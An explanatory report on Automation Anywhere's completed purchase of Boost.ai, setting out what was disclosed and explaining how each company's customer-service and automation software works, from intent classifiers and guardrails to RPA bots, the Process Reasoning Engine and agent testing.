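# Automation Anywhere's acquisition of Boost.ai

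## What did Automation Anywhere buy, and what has been disclosed?

On 24 November 2026 Automation Anywhere, a US software company, announced that it had completed its purchase of Boost.ai, a Norwegian maker of chat and voice software for customer service. The company did not disclose a price, according to *The AI agent wars are about to become the AI execution wars* (Dina, 2026), an article for the technology news site The Next Web.

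Automation Anywhere was founded in 2003 and is based in San Jose, California, according to *Automation Anywhere*, a profile by Sacra, which researches companies for investors. Its software does clerical work inside other companies' computer systems, and the company has more than 4,000 customers in over 90 countries.

Lars Ropeid Selsås, Hadle Ropeid Selsås and Henry Vaage Iversen founded Boost.ai in 2016. It sells mainly to regulated businesses and public bodies, and by 2021 its customers included the banks Nordea, DNB and Santander and the telecoms company Telenor, according to *Nordic Capital and Boost.ai announce partnership to accelerate growth* (2021).

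### The two kinds of software

Boost.ai makes conversational AI, software that interprets what a person types or says and replies in text or speech. For example, if a customer writes to her insurer that she moved house last week, the software has to recognise that she wants to change her address, ask for the new one and confirm it in ordinary language. Older products matched each message to a list of prepared topics. Many newer ones also use a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on vast amounts of text to interpret and write language.

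After that exchange, the old address is still in the insurer's policy system, its billing system and its customer relationship management (CRM) software, which stores records of customers and the insurer's dealings with them. Somebody has to change all three, and Automation Anywhere automates this kind of work.

Automation Anywhere's original business is robotic process automation (RPA), which uses software "bots" to follow fixed steps through other programs, often by working their screens as a clerk would. A bot opens the woman's record, types the new address, saves it and goes on to the next program. This works well until the screens or the cases change. Then the bot tends to stop or make a mistake, and a person has to step in.

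Automation Anywhere now also sells AI agents, which are programs in which an AI model chooses and takes steps towards a goal, using other programs as tools. Given the same change of address, an agent might check whether the new postcode alters the woman's premium, even though nobody wrote that step down. This makes the agent more flexible, but the insurer can no longer read the full list of steps in advance.

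The two companies' products already overlapped before the sale, though Boost.ai probably has most of its experience in conversational software and Automation Anywhere in software that carries out tasks. Boost.ai also calls its products "AI agents" and advertises some that move money between a customer's accounts and open insurance claims, so its software could already do some work in company systems. Automation Anywhere had acquired conversational software a year earlier when it bought Aisera, whose self-service agents handle requests in IT support, HR and customer service (Automation Anywhere, 2025).

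### The buyer's argument

According to Dina, Automation Anywhere says the AI agents that companies use today can answer questions and finish simple tasks inside a single application, but stall when a request involves several systems. Its examples include settling an insurance claim and replacing a bank card. Both require checking who the customer is, applying the company's policy, updating several systems and keeping an audit trail, which is a lasting record of who or what did each step, when and on what authority. When the agent stalls, an employee has to take over. Automation Anywhere calls this problem the "Autonomy Gap".

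The complaint deserves to be taken seriously because each system has its own logins, permissions and rules. Unlike answering a question, a job that spans several systems can fail halfway and leave matters worse than before. If the address change goes through in the policy system but fails in the billing system, the insurer will send its next bill to the old house while the woman believes everything is settled.

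Under the proposed remedy, Boost.ai's software holds the conversation and Automation Anywhere's platform carries out the steps behind it. Mihir Shukla, the chief executive, told the press that the platform already runs nearly half a billion agent and automation "executions" a year and that Boost.ai "gives it a front door". That description suits a company whose software mostly runs out of the public's sight. It also fits the purchase of Aisera, which Automation Anywhere described chiefly as a supplier of agents for IT departments, since an employee with a broken laptop needs a different interface from a bank customer with a question about a mortgage.

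Ankur Kothari, co-founder and chief operating officer, predicted that "the AI agent wars are about to become the AI execution wars." Suppliers have so far competed on how well their agents converse, and Kothari expects them to compete on how much work the agents finish. Automation Anywhere (2026) challenged "SaaS Giants" in the headline of its announcement, meaning the big suppliers of software that customers rent and use over the internet. According to Dina, the company also has in mind younger competitors that built their products around AI from the beginning.

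RingCentral, a US company that sells business phone and messaging services, describes the same gap in *The gap between AI engagement and AI execution* (2026), arguing that conversational AI can often start an interaction but that "human teams must still complete the work". RingCentral wants the conversational software to carry out tasks within the interaction, whereas Automation Anywhere would pass them to a separate platform. The two companies sell different products but describe the same problem, which is some evidence that customers complain about it. The evidence isn't strong, because each company has defined the problem so that its own product solves it.

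Dina reports no figure for how often today's agents stall on requests that cross systems, or for how many of those requests a joined product would finish. Some requests also go to staff by design. An insurer may want a person to review a large claim before paying it, for example, and better links between systems will not change that. The size of the Autonomy Gap therefore depends on how many hand-offs to staff come from technical failure and how many from choice, and nobody has published that split.

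### Facts, claims and plans

Automation Anywhere has completed its purchase of Boost.ai and has not disclosed the price. Nearly everything else that is public comes from Automation Anywhere. The company sent out its press release at 13:00 GMT on the Tuesday, and Dina published its article sixteen minutes later. Dina attributes the company's claims to the company, but an article published that quickly can only be an account of the announcement, not an independent check on it.

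Automation Anywhere says Boost.ai's software can handle more than 36 languages and resolves over 90% of live requests, Dina reports. The company also cites favourable rankings from Gartner, a US research firm that rates software suppliers. A prospective customer can check the language count in an afternoon. The 90% figure is much harder to interpret because companies count "resolved" requests differently. Shukla's figure of half a billion executions is harder still to relate to customer service, because one execution might be an agent handling a claim from beginning to end or a bot copying a file overnight.

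The combined product is still a plan. Dina writes, in the future tense, that Boost.ai's software will take customers' requests and Automation Anywhere's agents will then carry them out across the CRM and the core banking system (a bank's main record of accounts, cards and payments). The company's example of a customer reporting a lost card is an illustration of how the two products are meant to work together, not a result from a working bank.

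Only part of the order of events is public:

- **8 March 2021.** Boost.ai and the private equity firm Nordic Capital announce that Nordic Capital will invest. The founders and the earlier owners keep a stake.
- **4 November 2025.** Automation Anywhere announces that it has acquired Aisera.
- **18 August 2026.** Automation Anywhere announces a partnership with the government of Gujarat, in India. Automation Anywhere's *Press room* lists more than a dozen items from late March to this date, and none of them concerns Boost.ai.
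- **21 October 2026.** Boost.ai releases version 14 of its platform under its own name, with *boost.ai Puts AI Agent Control Back in the Hands of CX Teams* (2026). ("CX" stands for customer experience.) The release comes from Sandnes, a town next to Stavanger, where the company had its head office in 2021.
- **24 November 2026.** Automation Anywhere announces that the purchase is complete.
- **26 November 2026.** Boost.ai's website still runs under the old name, with a banner about the acquisition at the top.

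This list does not include the date the two sides signed. When a company is sold, the buyer and seller usually commit to the deal at signing, and ownership passes at completion. Both can happen on the same day, or completion can follow weeks or months later, after regulators approve the deal. Neither company seems to have announced a signed agreement before 24 November, in English or Norwegian.

The two sides probably signed privately at some point in 2026 and saw no need to announce it, but a signing on the day of completion would fit the record just as well. The headline "Completes Boost.ai Acquisition" hints at an earlier signing, since Automation Anywhere used "Acquires" for Aisera, but this is weak evidence. The version 14 release doesn't help much either, because a company being sold normally keeps trading under its own name.

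### What the companies have not disclosed

The price has not been disclosed, and outsiders have little to estimate it from. When Nordic Capital invested in 2021, Boost.ai reported annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its running subscriptions) of about 100 million Norwegian kroner at the end of 2020, or roughly $12 million at the exchange rate of the time. That figure is six years old, from when the company had just over 100 employees and was about to expand abroad. The two sides did not disclose the terms of that investment either, so there is no earlier valuation to use.

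Sacra estimates that Automation Anywhere had $640 million in annual recurring revenue at the end of 2022 and puts its value that year at $6.84 billion. The company appears to have been far larger than Boost.ai, but these figures are no guide to what it could or would pay in late 2026.

How Automation Anywhere paid is also not public. If it paid in cash, the sellers are free to leave. If it paid partly in its own shares, or promised further payments that depend on later results, the former owners still have a financial stake in whether the two products fit together. This matters to a bank that relies on Boost.ai because it affects how long the people who built the software have a reason to stay.

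There is no public commitment about those people. Dina's account of the announcement does not cover jobs, offices, who will run Boost.ai or whether it will keep its name. Automation Anywhere was still issuing news under the Aisera name in May 2026, six months after buying that company. Boost.ai's name may well last as long, particularly as Nordic banks know it and may not know Automation Anywhere's. But one earlier case is weak evidence, and Automation Anywhere could move Boost.ai's customer-service product to its main brand sooner than Aisera's IT product.

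The most important missing detail for customers is when a joined product will be released. When Automation Anywhere bought Aisera, Aisera told its customers to expect jointly engineered packages that would pair its AI agents with high-volume automation in IT, HR, finance and operations. The public plan for Boost.ai consists only of the division of labour and the lost-card example. Dina reports no release date and no list of the systems that the first version will connect to, and does not say whether existing Boost.ai customers will have to buy Automation Anywhere's platform to get the new functions. A bank that signs a contract in December 2026 should assume that it is buying two separate products from one owner, unless the contract states otherwise.

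## How does Boost.ai's software understand and answer a customer?

Suppose a customer opens the chat window on his bank's website and types "I left my card on the bus". Boost.ai's software handles the message in roughly five steps:

1. It picks which of the bank's AI agents should deal with the message. A bank might have one agent for cards and another for loans. Suppliers call this orchestration, a word that also covers deciding which program or person does each later step.
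2. It checks whether the message falls within what that agent may discuss.
3. The agent replies, either with text that the bank's staff wrote in advance or with text that an LLM writes on the spot.
4. If an LLM wrote the reply, the software checks it against the bank's own documents.
5. If the agent can't help, or the bank doesn't want it to, the conversation goes to an employee.

On the phone, the software also has to turn the caller's speech into text and its reply into speech.

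Most public information about these steps comes from Boost.ai's sales pages, which describe what the software does but seldom how. The outlines of its training courses are better evidence, because the company wrote them for people who operate the product. Neither source includes error rates, and the exact order of the checks is partly a guess.

### Sorting messages by intent

The oldest part of the product matches each message to an intent, which is something a customer may want to do, such as "report a lost card". Boost.ai calls this natural language understanding (NLU). The bank's staff write the list of intents and collect example sentences for each, such as "my card is gone" and "I can't find my Visa". A program called a classifier learns from the examples which wording goes with which intent.

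The classifier then scores each new message against every intent. NiCE's *Intents in Bot Builder* describes a rival product that picks the intent with the highest score, if that score is above a set threshold. Boost.ai's classifier probably works much the same way, though the company's public pages don't give its scores or thresholds.

The numbers below are invented for a bank with only three intents. The threshold is 0.4, which another chatbot supplier uses for its own engine, according to SentiOne's *Confidence in classification*.

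| Message | Report a lost card | Replace a damaged card | Raise a spending limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I left my card on the bus" | 0.88 | 0.09 | 0.03 | Treats it as a lost card |
| "My card doesn't work in shops" | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.38 | Asks again |
| "Can my daughter have a card too?" | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.15 | Treats it as a damaged card, wrongly |

The message about the bus is easy to classify. The card that doesn't work in shops might be damaged, or the customer might have reached his limit, and no score reaches 0.4. The agent therefore asks what he means, ideally by offering the two likely answers. Some products use more than one threshold. Cognigy, which also makes customer-service agents, lets companies set separate score ranges for accepting an intent, asking the customer to confirm it, and rejecting the message.

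The question about the daughter shows how a classifier can give the wrong intent a high score. The bank has no intent for an extra card. In this example the scores for each message add up to 1, as they do in many classifiers, so some intents on the list receive a score even when none fits the message. Raising the threshold to 0.75 would prevent this mistake, but the agent would then ask more customers to repeat themselves, including many whose messages it had classified correctly.

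The main advantage of this method for a bank is predictability. A given classifier scores the same message the same way every time, and the customer receives a reply that somebody at the bank wrote and a lawyer could have approved. Staff can also keep a file of test messages labelled with the correct intents and rerun it after every change. Boost.ai teaches this kind of work in *Onboarding add-on for Intent based routing*, which has one course on using test results to benchmark a classifier and another on "clean-up reports" that show where it needs improvement.

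The drawback is the labour of adding another intent, more example sentences and another reply for each new need. In a UK government catalogue, *Conversational AI powered Virtual Agents (intelligent chatbots), Voice and IVR*, Boost.ai advertised that its software could handle more than 10,000 intents. Adding an intent also affects similar ones. If the bank adds "order an extra card", the scores for "replace a damaged card" will shift, and some messages that used to go to the right place may no longer do so.

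### What an LLM adds, and what can go wrong

An LLM can interpret a question that nobody at the bank anticipated and write a reply to it, so it doesn't need a prepared intent for the daughter's card.

Suppliers usually have the LLM work from documents to keep its reply close to the bank's own rules. The common method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which *How to Build an AI Support Agent* (Tech With RJ, 2026) explains on the programming site freeCodeCamp. The software converts the documents into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, finds the few passages closest in meaning to the customer's question, and gives them to the LLM with the question. The LLM then writes the reply. If the bank has a page about cards for children, the father gets an answer based on that page.

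But an LLM produces text that is likely given its input and training, and likely text can be false. If the bank's page doesn't mention a minimum age, the LLM may add one that is typical of other banks. The invented age will read as smoothly as a real one, so the father has no way to tell. The wording can also vary from one customer to the next, so nobody can approve every reply in advance.

RAG also does little for customers who need something done. According to Tech With RJ, it works for frequently asked questions but fails when a user writes "my card was stolen". The system might retrieve an excellent article on card security, and the LLM might summarise it perfectly, but this would not block the card.

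### How Boost.ai combines the two

Boost.ai uses both a classifier and LLMs, and calls the combination "hybrid". Since 2023 it has moved much of the work from the classifier to the LLMs.

In version 12 of the platform, released in 2023, only the bank's staff could use the LLMs, which suggested replies, rewrote existing ones and produced example sentences for training the classifier. This was cautious, because an employee could check the text before any customer read it. In *Boost.ai Unveils Large Language Model Enhancements to Conversational AI Platform*, the company justified the design by saying that LLMs had "an 85% accuracy rate", which it considered too low to connect them directly to a bank's systems. It didn't name the test behind that figure, and the models it discussed, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are long out of date. Lars Ropeid Selsås, one of the founders, also claimed in the announcement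 that the hybrid outperformed either kind of model alone, but gave no results.

Generative Action, which became widely available on 30 April 2024, let an LLM write replies directly to customers. According to *boost.ai introduces generative action, enterprise-ready GenAI for customer service*, the bank could restrict the LLM to approved sources and set limits for each topic. The release also added "API hooks", which fetch information from other programs during the conversation, such as the date of the customer's next loan payment. "Action Hooks", also new, start a fixed sequence of steps when the conversation reaches something sensitive.

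Action Hooks are a sensible answer to the stolen-card problem. The LLM can recognise a theft even when the customer describes it in words that no one put in a list of examples. The agent then follows a fixed sequence, so the LLM doesn't choose which questions the agent asks before it blocks the card. The LLM can still miss the theft, in which case the sequence never starts.

In that announcement, Boost.ai's chief executive, Jerry Haywood, offered "risk-free AI solutions", while its chief technology officer, Rasmus Hauch, promised "minimal risk". Hauch's claim is the believable one, because limits on an LLM make invented answers rarer but don't rule them out.

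Later in 2024 the company added a toolkit for managing limits and knowledge sources in one place, which it announced in *boost.ai Introduces Global Management Toolkit for Enterprise Gen AI*. This matters in a big installation. If a bank changes its rule on what agents may say about interest rates, and the rule is stored separately in forty topics, somebody will probably forget to update one of them.

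The bank now chooses for each topic whether the agent gives a prepared or generated answer, according to Boost.ai's product page, *Build AI Agents that act, not just answer*. For instance, it might let an LLM answer questions about opening hours and travel insurance, and keep prepared text for complaints and debt.

Boost.ai has also changed how it routes messages to topics. *Multi-Agent AI*, the company's most detailed public account, describes an "Agent Orchestrator" that reads a short description of each agent and sends the message to the one that fits best. If the message is unclear, the orchestrator asks a follow-up question. It takes the conversation back when the customer changes the subject, and handles general questions itself when no agent fits. It uses the conversation so far, an LLM's interpretation and fixed rules. The company recommends fixed rules for processes where the law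 or the bank's policy requires a set path.

Routing by description saves the bank from collecting example sentences. *Intent classification*, from the manual for the open-source toolkit BESSER Agentic Framework, describes a similar method in which an LLM predicts the intent from instructions in ordinary language. It adds that a simple trained classifier is enough for some jobs, such as sorting replies to a yes-or-no question. Routing by description can also go wrong when descriptions overlap. If the card agent's and the loan agent's descriptions both mention "repayments", a customer who wants to pay off his credit card could be sent to either agent.

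A customer's own classifier was once the centre of Boost.ai's product, but it is now optional. In *Onboarding add-on for Intent based routing*, Boost.ai tells trainers that they need the course on classifiers only for "intent projects", not for projects that rely on the orchestrator. *Basic onboarding for AI Trainers* still recommends learning how to build a list of intents, even to people who don't plan to train a classifier, as an introduction to writing content.

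The product page still advertises "proven NLU", which the platform includes but a particular bank's installation may not. A bank that signed up in 2019 may run thousands of intents and its own classifier, while one that signs up now may have neither. The earlier customer's experience is therefore only a rough guide to how the software will behave for the newer one.

### Guardrails and Presis

A guardrail is a rule or check that limits what an agent may say or do. In August 2025, Boost.ai released a setup assistant for new agents. According to *boost.ai Unveils Get Started Wizard to Fast-Track AI Agent Setup for Enterprises* (2025), the assistant can switch on checks for invented answers and offensive content, along with guardrails for financial advice, vulnerable customers and comparisons with competitors. A bank can apply some guardrails to a single agent and others to the whole platform.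 For example, a loan agent may need rules about credit that would hinder an agent that books appointments.

These rules are hard to enforce. If a customer asks whether to move her savings into a fund, the agent may explain what the fund invests in but should probably not recommend it, and the line between explaining and recommending depends on wording. A model has to classify each case, and it will sometimes be wrong. Stricter guardrails let fewer bad answers through, but they also refuse more harmless questions and send more people to the call centre.

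On 10 November 2026, two weeks before the sale closed, Boost.ai announced a model of its own for such decisions in *boost.ai Launches Presis, A Self-Hosted AI Model Built for Speed & Accuracy* (2026). Presis, from the Norwegian word for "precise", is a classification model, so it sorts text instead of writing it. The company lists three jobs for it:

- **Routing.** Presis chooses which agent should take the message.
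- **Scope.** It detects questions that the agent shouldn't answer, such as a request for a recipe in a bank's chat window.
- **Grounding.** It checks whether the bank's documents support the reply.

Boost.ai made Presis by fine-tuning an existing model, which means training it further on examples of these tasks. Boost.ai also runs the model itself, so the software can make these three decisions without sending the customer's message to an outside AI company or waiting when that company's service is busy. Boost.ai says that Presis performs consistently at peak hours. Self-hosting covers only part of the conversation, because the bank still chooses a separate LLM to write replies, and that LLM may well belong to an outside supplier.

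The product page describes Presis as "up to 2.5 times faster than the models it replaces", then repeats the figure in large type without the "up to". It doesn't name those models, describe the test or give an accuracy figure. Accuracy would be more useful to know than speed, because a bank can tolerate a slightly slow decision more easily than a wrong one.

With Presis, Boost.ai has in a sense gone back to classifiers, but it now trains one itself instead of having each bank train its own. This saves the bank a lot of work but gives it less control. When a bank's classifier made a mistake, staff could add examples and retrain it. If Presis sends a message to the wrong agent, they can rewrite the agent's description, but the model belongs to Boost.ai.

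Even a perfect grounding check couldn't catch an error in the bank's documents, because it compares the reply with those documents. If the bank raised its fee for a replacement card last week and forgot to update the website, a reply that quotes the old fee will pass. Boost.ai offers automatic syncing of websites and files, but this only helps after somebody has corrected the source.

Banks therefore need to test the whole system, not only its parts. Boost.ai has a tool that uses AI to play different kinds of customer, according to *Conversational AI Platform*, an earlier version of its product page. The simulated customers try to persuade the agent to break its rules, test the guardrails and look for gaps in its knowledge. The tool can cover far more conversations than staff could type, though simulated customers may be more orderly than real ones.

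Version 14, from October 2026, added testing of LLMs, according to the subtitle of *boost.ai Puts AI Agent Control Back in the Hands of CX Teams*. This helps because suppliers release new models and withdraw old ones every few months, and a new model may word its answers differently or follow instructions less strictly than the one the bank approved. Version 14 also added a fully configurable chat panel and an AI tool that helps build connections to other systems. That tool is probably the "API companion" on the current product page, which builds a connection from a request in plain language.

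### What changes on the phone

Boost.ai's phone agents use the same routing and guardrails as its chat agents, according to *Multi-Agent AI*. In the standard arrangement, speech recognition turns the caller's words into text, the agent writes a reply, and a synthetic voice reads it aloud. Boost.ai's customers can choose their own suppliers for the speech recognition and the voice.

Delay enters at every stage, and callers notice it much more than people typing in a chat window. A gap of two or three seconds in a phone call makes many people say "hello?" and start again, which gives the software a second message to deal with. The delay might build up like this, again with invented numbers:

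| Stage | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Waiting to be sure that the caller has finished | 0.5 |
| Finishing the transcript | 0.3 |
| Routing and checking the scope | 0.3 |
| Writing the reply | 1.0 |
| Checking the reply against documents | 0.3 |
| Starting the synthetic voice | 0.2 |
| **Total** | **2.6** |

Presis would speed up only the routing and the two checks. If it made them 2.5 times faster, their combined time would fall from 0.6 seconds to 0.24, and the total would fall by about 14%, to about 2.2 seconds, which the caller would notice. Systems can also overlap some stages, for example by starting to speak while the LLM is still writing. But this conflicts with the grounding check, because the software can't take back a sentence that the caller has already heard.

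Mishearing is the more serious problem because it happens before any of the safeguards. Suppose a caller says "someone stole my card" and it is transcribed as "someone stole my car". If the bank also sells car insurance, the message goes to the claims agent. A confidence threshold won't help, because the transcribed sentence is clear. The agent has to confirm what it heard before it acts, particularly with names, amounts and account numbers.

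Dialects and accents make such errors more likely, and Norwegian has many dialects. Boost.ai chose Speechmatics, a British speech-recognition company, partly for how it handles them, according to AI Magazine's *Speechmatics and Boost.ai partner to power enterprise Voice AI*. Samantha Rosendorff, a Boost.ai vice president, praised its "accuracy, stability, and language coverage". A bank would want to know what share of words the software gets wrong in each dialect on ordinary phone lines, and could measure this with recordings of its own calls.

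On 30 September 2025, Boost.ai introduced Express Voice, a faster alternative for "instant speech-to-speech interactions" (*boost.ai Upgrades Voice AI with Express and Enterprise Modes*, 2025). In speech-to-speech systems generally, one model takes in sound and produces sound, which avoids much of the waiting between stages but gives other software less chance to check a written reply before the caller hears it. That may be why the company aimed Express Voice at quick conversations and kept a separate product, Enterprise Voice, for complex and regulated ones. The same release added live transcription, tools for tuning the speech recognition and "natural background audio", which presumably makes callers less likely to think the line has gone dead during a pause.

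Adaptive Voice probably followed in late 2025. Its announcement, *boost.ai Launches Adaptive Voice for Flexible Compliant AI Conversations*, gives almost the same customer numbers as the August 2025 release. Boost.ai presented it as a way for brands to control "their narrative and their brand identity" on the phone. This marketing language describes a benefit, and a buyer would need a demonstration to learn how Adaptive Voice differs from Enterprise Voice in practice.

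### Passing the conversation to a person

The agent may hand a conversation to an employee if the customer asks for a person, if it fails to understand the customer twice in a row, or if the bank reserves the subject for staff, such as a death in the family. The bank's setup of its agents largely determines which of these applies.

According to *Build AI Agents that act, not just answer*, the employee receives the conversation "with full context", so the customer doesn't have to explain everything again. The software also connects to call-centre systems so it can take account of queues, priorities and opening hours. Boost.ai doesn't say there what "full context" includes. A transcript is the minimum, but an employee who takes over a lost-card case has to start again unless they also know whether the customer has proved their identity and whether the card is already blocked.

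People lose cards at night, when the call centre may be closed. If it is, the agent has to either block the card through the bank's systems without help or tell the customer to call another number, which loses time.

Boost.ai's CX Insights tool also sorts conversations by outcome and gives reasons why the software handled a case or passed it to an employee, according to destinationCRM's *boost.ai Launches AI Powered CX Insights*. This could help a bank tell the hand-offs it wanted from those caused by a failure. The records are less reliable for customers who gave up, because someone who closes the chat window in frustration can look much like someone who got an answer.

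## How does Automation Anywhere's platform carry out a request?

When a customer tells Boost.ai's software that he has lost his card, the bank still has to block the card and send him a new one. Automation Anywhere wants its own platform to do that part. The platform includes bots and connectors that operate the bank's programs, and newer tools that choose the next step, assign it and track the result.

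Automation Anywhere's manuals and press releases describe these tools but give no error rates for everyday use.

### Two ways to operate another program

The cleaner way is to use an application programming interface (API), a channel that a program's maker provides for other programs. The platform sends a short message in a fixed format, and the other program returns a result or an error. Google Cloud, which sells tools for building customer-service agents, publishes a template that handles lost cards this way. To lock a card, the agent sends the customer's phone number, the card's last four digits, the type of lock and the reason. The bank's system returns a ticket number.

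An API keeps working when somebody redesigns the screen. The bank can also limit what each program may do through the API, for example by letting one block cards but not unblock them.

RPA uses the on-screen interface instead. A bot signs in with its own user account, types the card number into the search box, opens the record, presses "Block card" and reads the confirmation. It finds the button by its label, its position or its place in the page's code. If an update renamed the button "Card controls" and moved it into a menu, a clerk would find it within seconds, but the bot would probably stop. Worse, a bot that relies on position might press whatever is now in the old place. Slow pages and unexpected pop-up windows cause similar problems.

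Banks still need screen bots because many of their old systems have no API, or have one that covers only some functions. Adding an API to a decades-old system can be expensive and risky. Automation Anywhere's customers include banks with old applications on text-only "green-screen" terminals, according to WorkOS's *Two decades of automation, now supercharged by AI* (2026), an interview with the company's chief product officer, Peter White. Hardly anyone redesigns these screens, which is an advantage for a bot.

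Other suppliers of AI agents have the same need. HCLSoftware announced in September 2026 that it intended to buy Robotiq.ai, a Croatian RPA company, for bots that would let its agents work inside business applications (Nordqvist, 2026, *HCLSoftware plans Robotiq.ai deal to connect AI agents with older business systems*). Automation Anywhere already had bots and instead bought a company that makes software for talking to customers.

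A real installation would probably use both methods. Automation Anywhere lists ready-made connectors for SAP, Salesforce, ServiceNow and Workday, and a tool that generates others. The Salesforce connector would cover the CRM at many banks. The core banking system would more likely need a custom connector or a screen bot.

Automation Anywhere also uses AI to make on-screen automation less likely to break. Its Generative Recorder tries to repair a bot when a layout changes, and its UI agents navigate web applications without a fixed script. When it introduced the UI agents in May 2025, Automation Anywhere (2025) claimed "60% greater automation resiliency" for the platform but didn't define the measure. A bot that used to break ten times a year would break four times if the figure means 60% fewer breakdowns, or about six times if it means 60% more time between breakdowns.

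A newer product, EnterpriseClaw, extends this approach to terminals and to systems behind a company's firewall, according to ITOps Times. It was in public preview in May 2026.

This flexibility may also let mistakes go unnoticed for longer. A bot that can't find the "Block card" button stops, and somebody notices, whereas an agent may press another button that looks plausible. A bank could reasonably prefer the bot for tasks that move money.

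### Choosing the next action

The Process Reasoning Engine (PRE), which Automation Anywhere launched in May 2025, chooses what an agent should do next. A developer gives the agent a goal, a list of systems it may use and a set of tools, such as bots and API connections. PRE turns these into a plan. As the work proceeds, it decides whether to continue, try again or ask a person, according to Automation Anywhere.

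Automation Anywhere's example is an invoice that arrives by email. The agent works out what kind of document it is and uses another tool to extract the amounts. It then compares the invoice with the email, because the supplier may have written a correction there, and checks the supplier and order number against the buyer's records. Most invoices go straight through, and the agent sends doubtful ones to an employee. A fixed script can extract the amounts too, but it would usually miss a sentence such as "please disregard line two, we billed it twice".

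Automation Anywhere says it trained PRE on more than 450 million agent and automation executions and never uses customer data to train its automation models. Both statements can be true if the training records include the order of steps but leave out names, amounts and account numbers. The company doesn't explain what the records contain.

The only published accuracy figure for PRE's choices seems to be in *Automation Anywhere in 2026* (Joshi and Burgelman, 2026), a teaching case from Stanford's business school. Its summary states that PRE predicts workflow steps with 90% accuracy but doesn't describe the test. Even when the prediction is right, an agent can carry out the step incorrectly, for example by entering the wrong card number.

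In January, Automation Anywhere (2026) announced a set of ready-made agents developed with OpenAI for finance, HR, IT and customer service. OpenAI's models do the "reasoning and interpretation", and PRE chooses the next action and runs it under the company's controls. For example, an OpenAI model might identify two disputed payments in a long complaint, and PRE would then open a dispute for each. The division isn't clear-cut, because Automation Anywhere also describes PRE as a reasoning system. The announcement doesn't specify which OpenAI models are used or include test results.

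Dustin Snell, who runs this part of the business, told the press that most such projects fail because they are "either too autonomous or too constrained". According to Automation Anywhere, its own products combine AI reasoning, fixed steps and human judgement. *The Agentic Process Automation System Service Definition Document* (2026), which the company wrote for UK government buyers, describes a similar mix of LLM reasoning and fixed RPA and API steps.

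The platform still seems to carry out requests mostly through fixed steps. Automation Anywhere has written of its customers that "most processes remain largely scripted", with agents handling small segments, though it expects the share of AI decisions to grow. A bank has little reason to let an AI model invent the procedure for a lost card, because the right order of steps is known and hardly varies. An agent is more useful for unusual cases, such as a customer who reports a lost card but also mentions a payment he doesn't recognise.

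### Assigning the steps and keeping track

Mozart Orchestrator makes sure the steps happen in the right order. It consists of a design tool and an engine that runs the finished design. In the design tool, staff draw the process as a diagram that shows each step, the conditions for taking it, and the points where a person has to decide. The diagrams use BPMN, a standard notation for business processes.

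Automation Anywhere's *Mozart Orchestrator-FAQs* says that PRE determines "what needs to happen and why" while Mozart manages "how and when". For instance, PRE might help an agent decide that a lost card was probably stolen. Mozart would then make sure that the fraud team gets the case and that nobody orders a new card before the old one is blocked.

Mozart can assign a step to a bot, an AI agent, an API or a person. Automation Anywhere's *AI Orchestration* recommends bots for repetitive data entry, AI agents for reading and classifying, APIs for exchanging data between systems, and people for exceptions. In its loan example, fixed rules check the applicant's age and credit score, and an AI agent reads unusual proof of income. The outcome is automatic approval, rejection or review by an employee.

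The engine also keeps a record of each running job, including which steps have finished, which are waiting and what information it has collected. A replacement card, for example, may take three days to arrive, long after the chat has ended. Without this record, if the customer called on the second day, an employee would have to search several systems to work out what had happened.

Mozart can run independent steps at the same time. It can also pause for a person, retry a step after a temporary fault, and send a lasting fault to an employee. When an agent asks for customer data, the platform is supposed to check that the agent has permission, hide the fields its role doesn't need, and log the access with a reason.

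### Context Intelligence and its test

An agent's choices also depend on the information it receives. To decide where to send a new card, an agent needs the customer's address and the bank's rule about recent address changes, but not five years of card payments. Including those payments would slow the agent down, cost more, expose private data and perhaps lead it to overlook the rule.

In May, Automation Anywhere (2026) announced the Context Intelligence Graph, a tool for this problem. It connects to a company's systems, documents, policies and records of past work, and maps the links between them. For each step, it retrieves only the information it rates as relevant. Automation Anywhere planned to move the tool from preview to general release in the third quarter of 2026.

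This resembles retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), but Automation Anywhere says its graph also uses the relationships between data, processes, users and systems. In the card example, ordinary RAG might find every page about addresses, while a graph could link the step "order a new card" to the rule that applies to it. The idea is sensible, but a wrong or missing link would mislead the agent, as a badly chosen passage would in RAG.

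In the company's internal test, agents using PRE with the graph were more than 30% more accurate than agents using PRE without it. The test covered seven business domains, according to CoderLegion's *Automation Anywhere Brings Agentic AI Out of the Pilot Phase*. The company has not published the names of the domains, the number of tasks, the scoring method or the accuracy of either group.

"More than 30% higher" has two possible meanings. If the agents without the graph got 60 tasks out of 100 right, a 30% relative increase would mean 78 right and 22 wrong, while an increase of 30 percentage points would mean 90 right and 10 wrong.

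No score can exceed 100%, so an overall score that rose by 30% must have started at about 77% or lower. The agents without the graph therefore got at least 23 tasks in 100 wrong, or at least 30 if the company meant percentage points. The tasks may have been unusually hard, but either figure is a good reason not to let an agent work on a bank's systems with PRE alone.

The result also depends on what the agents had to work with before. If they had no access to the company's policies, almost any method of supplying the right policy would have helped. A comparison with ordinary RAG would be more informative, but Automation Anywhere hasn't published one.

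### Testing an agent before using it

AI Evaluations, which became generally available in May 2026, lets developers run an agent through a set of test cases. An LLM then grades the results, though people can do the grading instead. Automation Anywhere lists four measures:

- **Tool selection.** How accurately did the agent choose and use its tools?
- **Goal completion.** Did it finish the task?
- **Trajectory accuracy.** Did it follow the expected path?
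- **Human input.** How much of the work needed a person?

Trajectory accuracy matters because an agent can reach the right result in the wrong way. If an agent orders a new card before checking who the customer is, the card may still reach the right person, and the agent would pass a test that checks only the outcome.

The test run stops at the first step that needs a person. If an employee has to approve the new address, the test won't cover what the agent does after the approval. Automation Anywhere announced a separate product that simulates whole processes, including failures. As of May, it expected to release a preview that summer and make the product generally available later in the year.

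The rating scale is also generous. Automation Anywhere's *AI Evaluations summary view* rates any score above 80% as "Good". That may be acceptable for an agent that drafts summaries for staff, but an agent that completed 81% of its lost-card cases would also be rated "Good" while leaving 19 in every 100 customers with an unfinished job.

### How Boost.ai might connect to the platform

Neither company has published how the two products will connect.

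Both products already have parts that could fit together. Boost.ai's page *Unlock powerful integrations to supercharge your AI agent* advertises an API connector and says, "If there's an API, you can connect to it". The telecoms company Telenor has connected its Boost.ai agent, Telmi, to other software in more than 20 ways. Automation Anywhere says Mozart has web triggers, which start a process when something happens in an outside application. The platform also supports A2A and MCP, two standards for connecting AI agents with each other and with tools.

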